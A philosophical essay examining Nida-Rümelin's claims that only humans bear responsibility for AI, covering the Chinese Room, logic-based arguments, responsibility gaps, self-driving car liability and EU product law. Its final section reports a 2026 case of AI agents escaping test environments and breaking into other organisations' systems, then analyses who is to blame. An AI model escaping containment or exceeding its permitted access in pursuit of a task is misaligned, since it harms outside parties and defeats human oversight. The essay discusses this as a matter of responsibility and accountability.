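Nida-Rümelin's other arguments concern computation in general. In his essay *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* he rejects both strong AI, by which he means the claim that human thought is computation, and weak AI, the claim that computers could in principle simulate all of it. He argues against strong AI with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People pass him Chinese writing through a slot. He identifies the characters by shape, looks up which characters to send back, and becomes so good at this that a Chinese speaker outside believes someone in the room understands Chinese. The man does everything a computer running a program does, yet he understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

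The usual objection is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. Nida-Rümelin says that the room as a whole lacks what understanding requires. A Chinese speaker uses words to refer to things, pursues aims in speaking and forms expectations from what she hears, and the room does none of this. That is plausible for a room that only exchanges messages through a slot, but less obvious for a machine with cameras and arms that fetches the red cup when someone asks for it in Chinese and looks elsewhere when the cup is missing. The thought experiment shows that a perfect conversation does not prove understanding, which refutes anyone who equates understanding with behaviour, but it does not prove that no computer could ever understand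 anything.

Nida-Rümelin also endorses a more radical argument that Searle added later. Physics can completely describe the electrical states of a computer's parts. That description includes no symbols, grammar or algorithms, so these exist only for the people who interpret the machine. But physical descriptions do not include reasons either. In his own example of the running horse, Nida-Rümelin assumes that a complete physical explanation can leave something out, so he cannot use a complete physical description of a computer to rule out reasons there.

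### What Gödel, Church and Turing proved

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin also make an argument from mathematical logic against AI systems that work purely by processing symbols. They say that no algorithm can prove all the truths of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Because logic is essential to giving reasons, they conclude that weighing reasons cannot be purely mechanical.

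The premise is false. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that every valid formula of first-order logic has a formal proof. A program can check whether a given string of symbols is a formal proof, so a program that goes through all finite strings in order of length will eventually find a proof of any valid formula. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved a different result in 1936, that no procedure can decide for every formula whether it is valid. The search for a proof never ends if the formula is not valid, and no general method can recognise all such cases.

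An example is the formula

¬(∀x∃y Rxy ∧ ∀x ¬Rxx ∧ ∀x∀y∀z((Rxy ∧ Ryz) → Rxz)).

According to the formula, no relation R can have all three of these properties: everything bears R to something, nothing bears R to itself, and if x bears R to y and y bears R to z, then x bears R to z. The formula is not valid, because "less than" among the natural numbers has all three. A program that looks for a proof will run forever, and so will one that looks for a finite counterexample, since every counterexample is infinite. A person who thinks of the natural numbers sees at once that the formula is not valid.

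A programmer can add the natural numbers to the structures that the program tries, and then it finds the answer too, so the example doesn't show that the person has escaped the machine's limit. Church and Turing ruled out a method that works for every formula, and no human being is known to have one. People solve some cases and get stuck on others, as programs do. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld add in a footnote that people can usually prove a theorem without difficulty even when no algorithm underlies the proof. They mean that no Turing machine produces the proof's steps one by one, but every proof has such a machine, because for any finite sequence of symbols there is a Turing machine that prints it.

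Nida-Rümelin also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which is about mathematical theories. For any consistent theory T that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, there is a sentence about numbers that T can neither prove nor refute. A stronger theory can prove that sentence, so the theorem does not show that there are truths nobody can ever prove. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin cites the philosopher John Lucas, who argued that a person can see that T's unprovable sentence is true and must therefore be more than a machine that proves only what T proves. But without knowing that T is consistent, she can see only that the sentence is true if T is consistent, which T can also prove in the standard cases. There is no reason to assume that she would know T is consistent if T were complicated enough to capture all her own mathematical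 thinking.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are right that neural networks do not change the situation, since a network on a digital computer also runs an algorithm. But this point is hard to reconcile with Searle's later argument. If algorithms exist only as someone's interpretation, following an algorithm cannot be what distinguishes computers from brains, because someone might interpret a brain as following one too.

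### Can a machine discover something new?

In his essay, Nida-Rümelin also uses Karl Popper's argument from innovation against weak AI. If people were as deterministic as Turing machines, one could in principle foresee everything they would ever believe. Future knowledge would then already be part of present knowledge, and nothing in it would be genuinely new. Nida-Rümelin finds it more plausible that weak AI is false than that there is no genuine innovation.

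But a process can be deterministic even if nobody can foresee its result. A short rule determines every digit of pi, yet nobody knew the trillionth digit until a computer calculated it. Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Often the only way to learn what a program will produce is to run it, so running it gives us new knowledge.

AI has since produced better examples of disruptive innovation than digits of pi. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible, to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the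 conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

So a program can innovate, and Nida-Rümelin's argument fails in the form he gave it. He cannot defend it by pointing out that such systems use random numbers, because he and Weidenfeld insist that probabilistic machines are as different from people as deterministic ones. If he reserved the word "innovation" for new questions or whole new ways of seeing the world, most human discoveries would not count either, and the argument would have little bearing on ordinary deliberation.

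His account of responsibility holds up much better. People posed the problem, so the system needed great skill in choosing means to find the proof, but not strong autonomy. The proof is also correct whether or not the system understood it, so it doesn't weaken the Chinese Room argument. A mathematician can ask whether proving a theorem was worth doing, or drop the work to look after a sick parent. The proof is no evidence that the system could do either.

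### Not yet, or never?

In a footnote, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin deny that they favour the human species. They do not assume that only humans can be persons, and they do not rule out that AI systems in some distant future might have enough reason, freedom and autonomy to be responsible. Elsewhere Nida-Rümelin sounds more categorical. With Weidenfeld he writes that moral deliberation "can only be done by human beings", and a more recent announcement of a keynote in Düsseldorf describes his position as "the exclusivity of human responsibility".

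The bidt interview contains both categorical and cautious statements. Nida-Rümelin says that only humans bear responsibility, while Staudacher says that no machine will take over the weighing of reasons, "at least as long as artificial intelligence is based on algorithms". This suggests a way to reconcile the statements, on which digital computers could never be responsible agents but some future artificial being that worked differently might. That position needs an argument that algorithms cannot deliberate, and the arguments from Gödel and innovation do not show this. Staudacher adds that a spam filter decides nothing because its rules are already fixed. This is the earlier argument that a decision cannot be settled in advance, and it has the same weakness, since a fixed outcome can still depend on the weighing that leads to it. The cautious footnote is therefore easier to defend than the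 categorical statements.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also give a practical reason for caution. They argue that if software systems were conscious, we would have to restrict their use at once and grant them human rights, and we could no longer manipulate their software as we liked. Anyone who thought highly enough of AI to call it a person would therefore have to oppose much of what people do with it. This fits the title of a later chapter by Nida-Rümelin, on the paradox of the "AI-friendly anti-AI position". This argument is about the consequences of recognising machines as persons, and is not evidence that they are not persons.

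His theory also makes responsibility a matter of degree, since people are responsible only to the extent that they are free. There can still be a sharp line between no responsibility and some, so Nida-Rümelin can say that a chess program has none, however well it plays. Children are a harder case, because they gradually learn to question what they want. German criminal law holds nobody under fourteen responsible, but that age is a useful convention and doesn't mark the point at which a child gains a new capacity. If machines came to question their goals in the same gradual way, some of them would be slightly responsible for some of what they did. Nida-Rümelin could avoid that conclusion by requiring something that a being either has or lacks. Consciousness might be such a thing, but he would first have to make it part of his definition of responsibility.

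## If the machine is not responsible, is some person always responsible?

Even if machines are never responsible for anything, it does not follow that some person is responsible for whatever a machine does. When lightning sets fire to a barn, the lightning is not responsible, and usually no person is either. Nida-Rümelin therefore needs a separate argument for his claim that responsibility always lies with people. His definition of responsibility makes that claim harder to defend, because it covers only what a person could control and weigh reasons about. By that definition, a machine that nobody can control might do harm for which nobody is responsible.

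### Matthias's responsibility gap

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no human seems to be justly responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines make such gaps unavoidable. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, control passes from the maker to the user, because the user knows what the product will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

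Learning machines break this arrangement. According to Matthias, nobody can read what a neural network has learned the way one can read a list of rules. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, and its surroundings, as well as its designers, shape its behaviour. People often cannot supervise it because it is too fast or has better information than they do. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible. Matthias adds that doing without such machines is not realistic.

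One of his examples is a robot dog that can change the way it walks. It starts galloping because this saves battery power, and while galloping around the flat it runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

The argument moves too quickly from "nobody could predict the gallop" to "nobody had enough control". The designers let the robot alter its gait and gave it the goal of saving power. They could also have limited its speed, whatever its gait. People who know that a machine will make mistakes can weigh reasons for and against limiting the damage those mistakes could do. Matthias grants in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. For Nida-Rümelin it is the main point, because he holds people responsible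 for an action together with the probabilities of its consequences.

Suppose the manufacturer limited the robot's speed, tested it around children and warned the parents, who followed every instruction, and the child was still hurt in a way nobody had reason to expect. Then nobody did anything wrong. But such accidents happened before there were learning machines. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Köhler (2020) explains in *Instrumental Robots* that a responsibility gap is troubling because it seems that someone *ought* to be responsible. Given real precautions, the child's injury looks more like the loss of the Mars vehicle.

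### Who pays and who is to blame

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin answer that Matthias's conclusion does not follow in law, because the law already has several forms of liability without fault. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a pet dog must pay for a bite even if she did nothing wrong. Lawmakers can apply the same rule to learning machines, so that the injured child receives compensation.

This settles who pays, but not whether anyone is to blame. The dog's keeper can pay the whole bill and still rightly deny that the bite was her fault. The reply does succeed against part of Matthias's argument, since he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. But when a machine kills someone, the relatives may want a person to answer for the death, which an insurer's payment does not provide.

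### Delegating to a machine

Nida-Rümelin also gives a more ambitious answer in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, where he says that digital technology, paradoxically, broadens the responsibility of individuals and groups. Machines extend what people can do, so more depends on what people decide. He adds that nobody can escape this responsibility by delegating it to robots or self-learning software, and that the real agents, who are human, must not "duck away" behind the supposed autonomy of machines.

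He is right that delegating is itself an action that people need reasons for. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers chose to risk more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. They can justify that decision to a healthy woman who has spent weeks believing she was ill by telling her that missing a cancer would have been worse and that no specialist was available. But they may be unable to tell her why the program got her sample wrong. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about people who are supposed to check an AI system's decisions. If nobody understands how the system reached a result, they can at best explain the intentions behind its use.

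Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to a person, because a machine cannot take over responsibility. If a manager hires a competent accountant who then steals from the firm, the accountant is responsible for the theft. Nida-Rümelin concludes that when a task is delegated to a machine, the responsibility stays with the people who delegated it. But the machine's inability to take over responsibility does not show that those people keep all of it, since some of it may disappear.

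Köhler gives Nida-Rümelin some support. He argues against the philosopher Sven Nyholm's comparison of AI use to people acting together. Köhler thinks that people use AI systems as instruments, much as they use animals. A man who sets his dog on a visitor is responsible for the bite, even though the dog acts by itself. So a machine's ability to act by itself does not automatically create a responsibility gap. The comparison is less helpful when a dog that has never bitten anyone suddenly attacks a guest, which is the kind of case that worries Matthias.

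Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, points out that there may be responsibility gaps for praise as well as blame, and that the two are not symmetrical. People have different incentives to accept praise and blame, and must meet different conditions to deserve them. For example, a company may deny responsibility for an accident because nobody could have predicted it, but still want credit for an unpredictable discovery.

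Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, shares Nida-Rümelin's premise that only humans can be responsible, but leaves open whether they always can be, and which of them are. One difficulty is that an automated missile defence may have to fire before any human could decide. Nida-Rümelin can reply that somebody decided beforehand to switch it to automatic, and is responsible for that decision.

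The problem of many hands, which arises when many people contribute to a result, is harder to answer. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona as possible bearers of responsibility. Each had reasons only for their own part. If every part was reasonable given what that person knew, nobody may be to blame for the combination. Coeckelbergh asks whether society should create systems that leave no room for human agency. Nida-Rümelin's claim is more plausible as an answer to this question. The claim then means that people may hand over a task only if somebody can answer for that decision, and it does not imply that every accident has a culprit.

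### Crashes of self-driving cars

Nida-Rümelin discussed one kind of delegation, letting cars drive themselves, in detail well before the working paper. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) assume that autonomous cars will have fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver, and ask who should be responsible for the accidents that still happen.

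The manufacturer of a self-driving car is the obvious candidate, but full liability might make developing such cars too risky. Because the cars would save lives, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin see a strong moral reason to limit the manufacturer's liability. They would not protect a company that knowingly sells a car with serious safety defects, and they want to keep enough liability to encourage improvements.

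Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also answer an objection by the philosopher Patrick Lin. If autonomous cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. That looks like sacrificing some people for others, which Nida-Rümelin, as a critic of consequentialism, cannot accept. They reply that one has to judge the decision to introduce the cars by the risks at the time it is made. If the cars lower everyone's risk, they are in everyone's interest, including those who later die in one. The same is true of glued-in windscreens, which make cars safer but occasionally delay a rescue. The reply would fail if the cars increased the risk for an identifiable group, such as cyclists, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin admit would be a major problem.

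Another option is to require users to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this as long as it prevents accidents, but doubt that it will work once the cars are good. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Few people could stay alert for an even rarer event. If users have no real chance to prevent a crash, the state defames them by blaming them for a death.

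The remaining possibility is that users pay without being to blame. They know that cars endanger other people and use them anyway. Since they all take much the same risk, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that users share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly according to distance travelled. They reject holding each user personally responsible for his own car's crashes, because a user whose car crashes has acted no differently from the others and is merely unlucky.

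Suppose a million cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a year, crash once every two million kilometres and cause €20,000 of damage per crash. Together they would have 5,000 crashes a year, causing €100 million of damage. If all users split the cost equally, each would pay €100 a year, or one cent per kilometre. If users had to pay for their own crashes, up to 5,000 of them would pay €20,000 or more, and everyone else would pay nothing.

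This proposal brings Nida-Rümelin closer to Matthias, who also mentions taxes and insurance as ways of spreading the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin can explain why users should pay rather than society as a whole, since the users chose to take the risk. But users are responsible only for taking that risk, so there may still be nobody to blame for a particular death.

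### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would themselves be liable for the damage they cause. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into a fund for the victims.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reject this even if the fund would compensate victims properly, because robots lack the reason, freedom and strong autonomy that responsibility requires. In a footnote they consider a purely pragmatic version, which would not imply that the robot is really responsible, and ask what purpose it would serve. A robot has no money of its own to contribute, and lawmakers can set up a fund without declaring anything a person.

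The footnote is the better argument in a debate about law. A company is a legal person too, and nobody thinks it needs a mind of its own to owe money. Coeckelbergh replies to such comparisons that one can trace an organisation's responsibility back to human beings. Christian List disagrees. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he compares AI systems with companies and other group agents, and tentatively argues that both could be responsible in their own right under certain conditions.

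Köhler uses List and Philip Pettit's undemanding account of agency, in which an agent has to represent its surroundings, have goals for them, and act when they do not match those goals. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, probably qualifies, and so does a company. Responsibility requires more, and here the comparison between companies and programs favours Nida-Rümelin. A tobacco company can ask whether it should go on selling cigarettes because its directors can ask that, whereas AlphaGo Zero has no directors and cannot ask whether it should go on playing Go. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they work as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers the liability. Nida-Rümelin could accept such an arrangement without regarding the system as a moral agent.

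European law has not adopted the electronic person. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold, the feature that Matthias thought the law could not handle. They may also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology's complexity would make it excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

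The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. Matthias imagines a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting until he misses an expensive meeting. The executive would get no compensation under the directive. In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in court. Buddeberg describes it as adopted, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims who need to prove fault therefore still depend on national rules.

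### Political and shared responsibility

Nida-Rümelin's book *Verantwortung* describes political responsibility as a kind of responsibility that someone always bears. As Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin summarise it, this responsibility does not require personal misconduct. A minister has to answer for every decision of the ministry, although she could not check them all. They call this responsibility largely a fiction that exists so that the public can control the government effectively.

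A company could likewise appoint someone to answer for everything an AI system does, and this rule would ensure that some person was always responsible. A defender of electronic persons might ask why this fiction is any better than electronic personhood. One answer is that a minister can explain what happened, change how the ministry works, and resign. But she may have had no reasons of her own for the decision she answers for, so this is not responsibility as Nida-Rümelin defines it. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin say that their argument concerns only personal responsibility.

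His account of cooperation suggests that people who act together are each responsible for doing their part in the joint action. This would cover a team of engineers who build a system together, but it does not cover people who never had a common plan. In an example Coeckelbergh mentions, developers make face recognition software for medicine and the police later use it for surveillance.

Buddeberg argues that people can share responsibility without a common plan. The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel held that all members of a society are jointly responsible for discovering problems and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. Iris Marion Young, writing about sweatshops, argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, in a degree that depends on their power. Buddeberg applies this idea to the badly paid workers who label training data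 for AI systems. A customer who uses such a system shares the task of improving the workers' conditions, even though that customer has not wronged any particular worker.

This fits Nida-Rümelin's remark in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* that machines cannot replace the "cultural and social responsibility of human societies". It also explains how people can have duties concerning AI even when nobody is to blame. But it is mainly about what people should do next, so the victim of an accident cannot use it to establish who was at fault. Buddeberg offers it to supplement individual liability, not to replace it.

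### AI agents that left their test environments

A case from 2026 shows how Nida-Rümelin's theory might work in practice. The analysis below is not his own.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), though a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers these incidents, but people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna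 Virkkunen: AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

If the agents broke in to complete tasks people had set them, they were at most weakly autonomous and therefore not responsible. Presumably nobody at the companies had a reason for the break-ins either, since nobody intended them. If people are responsible for exactly the things they have reasons for, nobody is responsible for the break-ins themselves.

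But people did have reasons for running the tests, for choosing what the agents could do, for relying on the barriers around them and for deciding how closely to watch. Under the theory, their responsibility depends on what they knew, what they could have found out, and whether their reasons justified the risk to outsiders. If an engineer had warned that the agents could reach the internet and a manager had gone ahead to meet a deadline, the manager would bear much of the responsibility. If independent experts had searched for a way out and found none, the people involved would be much less to blame. Fining the company would not settle whether the people in it were responsible, which is Nida-Rümelin's question.

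As with the two speeding drivers, a laboratory that took the same risk, but whose agents happened to stay inside, is responsible for the same thing as the two companies whose agents broke into other organisations. This fits a law against poor risk assessment. It fits less well with the perspective of those organisations, which have a complaint against the two companies but not against the laboratory. Nida-Rümelin can agree that only the two companies owe compensation, but he has to deny that they deserve more blame than the laboratory.

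Matthias's argument is also weaker for later incidents than for the first. Once a company has disclosed such a break-out, developers who run similar tests can no longer excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have predicted it.
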